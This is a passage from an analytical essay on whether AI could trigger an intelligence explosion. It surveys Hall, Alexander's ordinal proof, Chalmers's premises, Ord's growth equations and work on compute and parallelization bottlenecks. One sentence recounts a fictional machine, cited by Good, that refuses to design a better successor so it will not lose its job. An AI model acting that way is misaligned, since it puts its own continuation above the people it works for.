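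Hall attributes the limit to search. A program of this sort builds new structures out of old ones, so each success gives it more combinations to try. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, and a thousand make nearly half a million, most of them worthless. Unless the program also gets better at ignoring the worthless ones, it slows down as it succeeds. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, ran into the same limit.

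Believers in the fallacy also argue that all learners must make assumptions. A learner with strong assumptions learns quickly, but only about a narrow range of things, and can easily get stuck on a mediocre answer. Weaker assumptions make it more general but leave it unable to handle sizeable problems. On this view, anything that learns fast enough to be useful will eventually reach the limit of what it can learn. Animals seem to fit the pattern. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never create an artificial chimpanzee, and even humans settle into a stable adult understanding of the world.

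Hall thinks the issue is whether there is some level of ability at which a learner can keep improving itself without limit. He calls this universality. Being able to build an equal would not be enough. People might build an AI as clever as a person, and that AI might build another just as clever, without either being able to build a cleverer one.

Hall concludes that universality is possible, and his main example is the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and can become set in their ways, but the community keeps replacing its basic assumptions, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He also uses the community to answer the argument about assumptions. Its members start with different ones, and it can search among them until it finds some that suit the subject. Evolution may be another example, since it also works by search. If growing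 complexity always made search fail, life should not have developed beyond single cells.

Hall argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates the scientific community. He therefore thinks self-improvement could continue without limit once there is a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Since one machine of average human ability would not be enough, he expected any take-off to be slower than people such as Vinge feared.

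Hall makes a good case against a fixed ceiling, but his answer takes the scientific community as its model and depends on members who think differently. A thousand copies of one AI would all start with the same assumptions. A community can also keep learning for ever but more and more slowly, as the long fall in research productivity suggests. Hall wrongly expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models learned to program early, and programming is the skill that a self-improving program most needs.

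### A proof that the designer ranks higher

The mathematician Samuel Alexander tried to support the objection with logic alone. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) describes a machine shut in an empty room, where it does nothing but endlessly list the facts it knows. Everything the machine "knows" is true, and it knows all the logical consequences of what it knows.

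Alexander compares such machines by the size of the ordinals they can name. Ordinals extend the ordinary counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first ordinal larger than all of them, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much further on, ω². He uses ordinals because any machine can keep counting through the ordinary numbers, so those numbers can't distinguish one machine from another.

The machines name ordinals with computer programs. A program is a genuine name if everything it prints is a genuine name, and it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals whose names it prints. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only that first program stands for 1. A program that runs forever, printing names for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. To name larger ordinals, somebody has to see the pattern in the names so far and go beyond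 it, and Alexander conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the last. He defines a machine's level as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a genuine name.

Suppose that a designer, A, knows the code of its product, B, and knows that B is truthful, meaning that whatever B claims to know is true. Then A must have a higher level than B. The proof has four steps.

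1. Because A knows B's code, A can write a program P that prints every name B knows to be genuine.
2. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all these names really are genuine.
3. A program that prints only genuine names is itself a genuine name, so A knows that P is one.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything B can name, which is exactly B's level. A can name that ordinal, so A's own level must be higher.

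The argument is a little like the children's game in which one player names a big number and the other says "plus one". No machine can outdo itself this way. The logician William Reinhardt had already shown that a machine of this kind cannot know both what its own code is and that it is truthful.

A second result follows even if ordinals do not measure intelligence. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω, for example, lands on an ordinary whole number, perhaps a million, and at most a million steps can follow. So there can be no endless chain of machines in which each machine knows the code of the next and knows that the next is truthful. If designing a machine always requires this knowledge, the sequence of designs must end.

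Alexander thinks his results make an intelligence explosion less than certain, but he does not claim that they rule it out. Even on his own terms, machines could improve a lot without matching their designer. He imagines a master who designs better and better assistants forever, keeping them all less intelligent than the master. If the master's level were ω, the assistants' levels could be 1, 2, 3 and so on.

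The proof applies to real AI only if its conditions hold, and the first is that the creators know the AI's code. The developers of a neural network have all its numbers, so in principle they could write a program that runs the network on every possible question and lists its answers. In this thin sense they know its code, although they could not explain how it works. Alexander cites the logician Kurt Gödel's remark that a creator must know all the properties of his creatures because they have only those he gave them. This is close to Lovelace's objection, and Turing's example of the ignorant teacher is a good reply to it. But the proof requires only that the developers have the code, not that they understand it, so it can still apply to neural networks that nobody can explain.

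Alexander himself points out an exception for joint designers. If two machines each write half the code of a third and keep their halves secret from each other, neither knows the whole code, so the proof does not apply and the new machine might outrank them both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. The exception does not help AI companies much because, although their engineers divide the work, anyone with access to the finished file has all of the code.

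Truthfulness is a much bigger problem for the proof. Alexander assumes that a designer who wants a highly intelligent product will make sure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods. Language models make false statements, including mathematical ones, and their developers cannot rule this out. Developers may well want a model that is always right, but the proof requires them to know that they have one, and tests can show that a model is usually right. Developers who release a model on the strength of tests do not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not rank them above the model.

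The condition could hold for a machine that output only results that a trusted proof checker had accepted. Its makers would know its code and know that its claims were true, so they would outrank it by Alexander's measure, even if it proved in an afternoon what they had failed to prove in their whole careers. This is because the idealisation credits them with every consequence of what they know and gives them unlimited time to work it out. Turing had objected to the same assumption in 1950. Alexander adopts it openly because it makes the mathematics possible, but it removes speed from the comparison, and in practice a faster machine could discover things that its makers never would.

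### A threshold for self-improvement

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was puzzled that machines generally make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are and, over many generations, more complex. He suggested that machines below a "critical size" can only build simpler ones, but machines above it can build others that are equally or more complex, and that this process might even become explosive.

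To show that this was possible, he designed a machine that could reproduce itself. It has a builder, which constructs whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates tapes, and a controller. Its own tape describes all three parts. The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The builder then follows one copy to construct a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. If the machine also has an additional part, and a random change to the tape improves that part, the offspring inherits the improvement. A machine can thus produce something more complex than itself without anybody designing the difference. This doesn't directly answer Chollet, because complexity is not intelligence, but it does show that a maker need not always produce something lesser than itself.

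Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for AI. They think that sustained self-improvement requires introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own workings well enough to find and correct its faults. Their starting point is a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure f that always turns one program into another, there is some program e for which

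φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

φ_e is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that both programs give the same output for every input, so e behaves exactly like the program that f produces from it. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and changes the program to improve the score. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program does all this to its own code. A program can therefore examine and rewrite the whole of itself without paradox.

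They also conjecture that only a system with this structure can keep improving itself without human help. In their view, current language models have at most a partial form of this structure. Models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, they often fail to correct their reasoning mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse. Even agents that rewrite their own code depend on tests that people designed.

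Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it outside their formal model. Evolution improved animal brains for hundreds of millions of years before any animal could reflect on its own thinking. A simpler explanation for the failures of current models is that they cannot reliably distinguish good changes from bad ones, and a complete description of themselves would not give them that ability. Zhang and colleagues themselves prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

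Runaway progress also does not require a machine that improves itself alone. People and AIs working together in a laboratory can inspect, alter and test a model that has no access to its own workings. They will not be able to prove that the next model is better in every respect, but a program with full access to its own workings could not prove this either. Zhang and colleagues cite Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. The program would have to test its changes and keep those that scored well, much as human developers do now.

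## The view that the first machine need only match its makers

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, who had sold some of Britain's first commercial computers, said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good repeated the remark in his 1965 paper as an example of how highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth its price. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

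The factor of two was little more than a guess, and there was no need to concede so much to Bowden in the reply. A child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, and nobody can then copy the researcher's brain. But a million copies of a machine equal to a good researcher could be at work as soon as there were enough chips to run them. If that were enough to set off runaway progress, the first machine would only have to match its makers, and premise 7 of the bootstrapping objection would be false.

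Chalmers treats a machine that equals its makers as a step toward one that surpasses them. Ord and several economists ask how far progress could go if machines never surpassed their makers and only became cheaper and more numerous.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

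- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. The timing is loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Good had already considered lack of interest. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

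Chalmers makes his task harder by leaving speed out of his measure of intelligence, so a mind that runs a thousand times faster but is otherwise unchanged does not count as AI+. But he judges intelligence only by behaviour, which spares him from having to settle whether a machine could be conscious.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. Evolution still counts against premise 8 of the bootstrapping objection, because natural selection has no intelligence yet produced people, which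 shows that a process can produce something more intelligent than itself.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent AI. Human reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Chalmers points out that improving how people have sex does not make their babies more intelligent, though genetic engineering might change this.

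Brain emulation has a similar problem. A crude simulation of a person's brain might get better as engineers added detail, but once it behaved just like the original, further detail would only make the copy more exact. Engineers would have to do something else to get a more intelligent system, such as modifying the simulated brain or using it to learn how thinking works.

Chalmers expects the other main routes to be extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program they have written. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, its developers could improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. If artificial evolution produced it, they could improve the evolutionary procedure or run it for more generations. And if emulation came first, many emulated researchers on fast hardware could look for an extendible method.

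Strictly speaking, this step contradicts premise 8, not premise 7, because the people who extend the method build something more intelligent than themselves. Chollet would say they cannot. But on Chalmers's account they only have to find a change to the procedure that gives better results, which they can do by trial and error, without thinking of everything the new system will think of.

Someone could still reply that the method might stop working at the human level, either because humans are about as intelligent as anything can be or because human-level systems happen to be the best that humans can make. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. The second would be an odd coincidence unless something tied a system's intelligence to that of its makers. Learning from human examples might do that, so his case is stronger for systems that also learn from other sources.

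### From a better designer to a much better one

To argue for the amplification premise, Chalmers labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator as AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount, δ. It should therefore be able to create a system, AI₂, that exceeds it by at least δ. AI₂ can do the same, and after enough repetitions the result is AI++.

This works only if more intelligent systems are also proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who reject it. Chalmers describes how it might fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might allow only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each generation would be more intelligent than the last, but intelligence would level off about 21 per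 cent above its starting point.

The thesis is also hard to test because nobody has an agreed scale of intelligence. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore offers a version that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability that helps a system create other systems with the same ability, and he suggests programming. If people can create a system that programs better than they do, and better programmers can create still better ones, then programming ability will explode. Other abilities will explode with it only if they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

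This version makes the first machine's task easier. It could be worse than its makers at most things if it were better at programming and programming were the skill that mattered. Chalmers even allows that the loop could start with a system far below human level overall, if that system could improve itself. He adds that nobody has clearly shown such a system to be possible, and the history of programs that stalled suggests building one is at least difficult.

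### An AI that could do its makers' job

Loosemore and his co-author, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, say the only absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion is that someone build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) clever enough to understand its own design. An AGI is a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They think a sufficiently able AGI would meet this condition automatically, because at least some humans would understand its design, and a machine with the full range of human abilities could understand it too.

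They add that the average human is the wrong standard. A machine might be clever enough to run a household, and so count as an AGI, without being any use in an AI laboratory. They date the start of the explosion from the day a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work" at such a laboratory. On their view, the first machine has to match the people who make AI at making AI, so Chalmers's "AI", which need only equal an average person, would not be enough.

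It is unclear how much self-understanding this requires. Developers keep building better neural networks without understanding most of what happens inside them, and an AI that understood no more than they do could presumably do the same. The prerequisite is therefore reasonable if it means the AI must be able to do what its makers do, but probably too strict if it means the AI must be able to explain its every thought.

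Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that an AI that found its own software too complicated to improve could develop faster hardware instead. A machine with parts as slow as neurons would exchange information among them about once a millisecond, so they consider a thousandfold increase in speed a conservative estimate of what electronics could provide.

How quickly the intelligence explosion began would depend on the hardware the first AGI needed. If it needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but not a million. If it ran on ordinary hardware, its owners could have a large workforce of AGIs almost at once. Loosemore and Goertzel imagine the AGI taking five years to double its intelligence in the slower case and two months in the faster one.

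More recent accounts focus less on a single machine that understands itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop as the growth of a workforce. It also notes that this kind of feedback is not new, since computer chips have long run the tools used to design better chips. Such a loop can exist for decades without producing runaway growth, which depends on how strong the feedback is.

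### What happens when AI supplies the labour

Ord adapts Jones's growth equation to AI researchers by setting their labour L equal to CA, computing power times software efficiency:

dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, the returns parameter r is 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

Suppose the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Because some of their work is duplicated, their output rises by a factor of 2^λ rather than 2. The easier ideas have already been found, so each further percentage gain takes 2^β times as much work. Progress speeds up if the researchers' output grows by more than the work needed for each gain.

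With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling the workforce raises its output by 52 per cent, while the work gets 32 per cent harder. The growth rate rises by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. With the two values swapped, output rises by 32 per cent and difficulty by 52 per cent, so each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

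These small differences add up. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took one year.

| Who does the research | λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| Fixed number of people | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 47 years |
| AI | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 20 years |
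| Fixed number of people | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.52 | 122 years |

The loop makes a large difference even when r is below 1. In the third row, progress keeps slowing, but the AI researchers still finish in a sixth of the time that a fixed number of people would need. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out progress that keeps accelerating by itself, but it does not show that AI labour would have little effect on the pace.

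More chips would help too. With λ = 0.6, doubling C makes progress about 52 per cent faster at every level of A. But it does not change r, so a single purchase of chips cannot turn a loop that slows down into one that speeds up.

### A labour explosion

Good imagined machines that became more and more intelligent, but in Ord's equation they only become cheaper to run, which is why he calls the result a labour explosion. So even if Premise 8 is true of general intelligence, growth would still run away whenever r was above 1.

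Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought greater gains than making it cheaper. But this bound depends on the equation's assumption that AI already does all the research and does it as well as people can.

Modellers prefer efficiency to intelligence partly because efficiency has natural units. A program that does the same job with half the computing power is twice as efficient, but nobody can say what it would mean for a program to be twice as intelligent. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and by that measure the programs have improved exponentially. Whether intelligence is growing faster than exponentially could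 depend on a similar choice of scale.

### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into a finite time. In the first row of the table, they would all be over after about 7.7 years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that time, which mathematicians call a singularity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for growth of this kind, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside.

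Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The usual view is that the equation might fit well for a while and then fail. His own point is that growth can be faster than exponential without any vertical asymptote, even on paper. The simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10, it might reach 100 after one period, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. A soon exceeds any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. Growth might take this form if AI researchers learned a little from each other, so that each became slightly more productive as their total number grew. Kurzweil preferred this equation to those with a vertical asymptote because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

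This exception matters little on its own, since almost any change to the equation removes it. Ord's more important argument concerns the generation time. In an equation like dA/dt = kA^r, every improvement contributes to further research at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one.

If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at time 1. If instead the gains arrive only at the end of each unit of time, so that each generation adds A² to the current value, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but A is only 2 at time 1. It stays finite at every later date too, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each has added a finite amount. A vertical asymptote is therefore impossible when the generation time is fixed, or when it shrinks but never falls below some minimum,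 however large the improvements are.

The asymptote can return only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If the generations take 1 year, then a half, a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit within two years. A then passes every limit even if each generation adds just one unit to it. If they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without bound and there is no asymptote. Yudkowsky's designers who run on their own chips are a case of the first kind. Chalmers gives a similar example, in which each machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and adds that the laws of physics would stop the series.

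Ord thinks practical limits would stop it much sooner. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology can take decades, and designing a better pretraining process, the long first stage in training a language model, takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and organise its work, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so improving it repeatedly would probably soon stop helping.

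He therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Eventually it levels off because there is little left to improve, or because the data, the hardware or the basic type of AI sets a limit.

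This weakens the case for a literal singularity, but it hardly affects the precondition argument. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of human-speed progress. That would already be runaway progress in the sense MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind.

### How strong the loop is

In a 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson treated the strength of the loop as something to measure. They assume that AI research is already fully automated and ask about the returns to work on software. In the simplest version of their model, this return is the number of times efficiency doubles each time accumulated research effort doubles. It equals λ/β, so it is above 1 exactly when Ord's r is, though the two numbers differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for instance, the return is 1.5 and r is 1.2.

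Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adapts this approach to AI research that is only partly automated. He divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. Each has its own return:

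Efficiency return = λη / β

Capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. A third number, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people, the returns to both efficiency and capability must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI workers keeps growing, but the tasks that only humans can do hold up progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

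The possible speedup depends heavily on σ, for which Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour could make research up to about six times as fast as with humans alone if half of the tasks were automated, and about 370 times as fast if nine-tenths were. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, the limits would be only two and ten times.

Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) from data on recent progress. He bases this on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would take, and on an assumption about how many longer tasks research contains. His estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, growth would get only about 5 per cent faster each time accumulated research effort doubled. It would get about a third slower at the bottom of the interval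 and, provided capability kept up, nearly triple at the top.

When Tadepalli ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, 49 per cent of the runs produced a self-sustaining explosion, so the data do little to settle the question. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the runs.

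Feedback loops outside software could add to this one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. That figure assumes those levels of automation and does not predict when they will be reached. Growth could therefore become explosive even if the return in software alone is too low to cause it, provided other sectors make up the difference.

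Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rougher odds for the separate loops, based on judgement rather than calculation. The research organisation puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent, with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The software figure is almost the same as Tadepalli's, but the two are not fully independent, because Tadepalli discussed his work with Davidson and presented it at Forethought.

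Better data would narrow the ranges but might not settle what happens later. Ord points out that a return above 1 can later fall below 1, and vice versa. Predicting the whole course of an explosion from a few years of measurements requires assuming that the equation keeps the same form at levels of technology nobody has seen. All these models also treat λ as a constant. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes that for very large workforces, though it still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion.

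### Whether many equal minds make a better one

In Jones's equation and Ord's, researchers differ only in how much they produce, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. More students would run more experiments, but they might never think of the one worth running.

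This is a serious problem for anyone who expects many mediocre AIs to set off runaway progress. It is less serious if the first machine really matches its makers. A thousand copies of an AI as good as Radford would not need their numbers to make up for a lack of ability, at least on the kinds of problem that people like him have solved before. Human researchers of roughly this ability have produced all of the progress so far, and it would be strange if more of the same work, done faster, produced none.

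However, copies do not bring the variety of a human research community, and some problems may need a kind of thinking that no human has. Chalmers's amplification premise requires AI systems to get past such problems, because it predicts machines far more intelligent than any human. The labour explosion does not require this, so it could continue for a long time without producing an ultraintelligent machine. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current types of AI good at everything, since they might not improve in fields where nobody has a clear way to rate answers. If he is right, a million artificial researchers could speed up work that people already know how to judge without discovering how to make a better mind.

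## The view that research is not limited by thinking alone

Some critics accept that machines may match or surpass the people who build them, but deny that this would lead to runaway progress. They argue that research also needs experiments, equipment, factories and time, and that even a million brilliant machines would have to wait for these, as people do. Most of these critics dispute the second half of premise 1, that the supply of cognitive labour sets the pace of progress.

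### The arithmetic of the slow remainder

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 75 spent thinking and 25 spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the thinking to 7.5 days, but the experiments still take 25. The project now takes 32.5 days, which is about 3.1 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 25 days, so faster thinking alone could not make it more than four times faster.

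In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − s). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run on extra processors.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
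|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind therefore requires thinking to make up more than 90 per cent of the work. Loosemore's hundredfold acceleration requires more than 99 per cent. Yudkowsky's guess that brains a thousand times faster would give a 50-fold speed-up implies a share of about 98 per cent. None of them had measured this share.

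The same formula limits what better laboratories could do without AI. If thinking takes 75 of the 100 days, instant experiments would make the project only a third faster. Runaway progress would need both faster thinking and faster experiments. The arithmetic is therefore a good objection to the claim that AI would be enough for runaway progress, but only a weak one to the claim that AI is necessary for it.

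The limit is also less firm than it looks. The formula assumes a fixed 25 days of waiting, but the thinkers might shorten this by running experiments side by side, or by planning them better and needing fewer. And s can grow, for instance if AI learns to operate laboratory equipment.

### What fills the slow share

Much of the waiting in AI research is for computers. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Computing power is also scarce, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes three uses that could each run short of it: experiments, training new models, and running the AI researchers themselves.

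Data may also run short. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. Developers have partly overcome this in mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from whether its own attempts succeed. They can also improve an existing model repeatedly without a new training run, though nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

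In other fields the slow share is probably larger. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate large amounts of energy. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. If clinical trials took six of the ten years needed to develop a drug, an AI that did the rest instantly would make development only about 1.7 times faster. AI software could therefore improve at a runaway pace while medicine sped up only modestly.

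### Whether thinking can replace computing power

The speed-up formula allows no substitution between thinking and experiments beyond a fixed limit. But a firm short of chips might compensate with more thought, by choosing its experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models first. How far it can do this depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which Tadepalli's model also uses. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for cognitive labour and computing power in AI research.

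They write research effort as

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is cognitive labour and γ is the weight of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, more labour can keep raising research effort without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1. When σ = 0.5, this equation becomes the speed-up formula.

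The next table shows how far research effort rises if labour has a weight of three-quarters and computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 3.1 times | 4.0 times | 4 times |
| 0.89 | 5.3 times | about 95 times | about 74,000 times |
| 2.58 | 7.1 times | about 630 times | none |

Whether growth can accelerate forever depends on whether σ is above or below 1. For the first thousandfold increase in labour, it matters more whether σ is near 0.5 or near 0.9, because the ceiling of 74,000 at the higher value is hardly a practical obstacle.

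Whitfill and Wu also work out the conditions for an intelligence explosion if AI could fully replace human researchers. With σ above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the same condition as Ord's. With σ below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But if β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

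Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The data covered 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers can readily replace each other.

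Their second model gave the opposite result. It assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as a company's biggest AI models, so each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

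The data cannot show which of these models is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second regression.

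The first estimate is also uncertain. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. When they used only the years since 2020, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

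Later work has clarified the question more than answered it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but finds it unclear whether they must. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at such predictions. Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power used for experiments. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore prevent an explosion even in the 49 per cent of his runs that produced one.

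More direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research. Its developers ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model could not sit idle between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text) or its current experiment had finished. The model's score, which they call a compute multiplier, rose with the amount of thinking. So extra thought can help a researcher make better use of experiments, at least for this model and these tasks. But a result from four settings does not give a value for σ or show that thought could replace experiments on the largest models.

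### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips for every experiment, researchers might duplicate each other's work. A bakery that doubles its staff, ovens and flour can bake twice as much of the same bread, but a research team gains almost nothing by making the same discovery twice. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

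Jones's equation allows for some duplicated effort through λ, but it sets no limit on how much labour a field can use at once. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would work about 4,000 times faster, and finish a ten-year programme in less than a day. A billion times as many would need about 20 minutes. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. His example is a robot factory, which no number of today's engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

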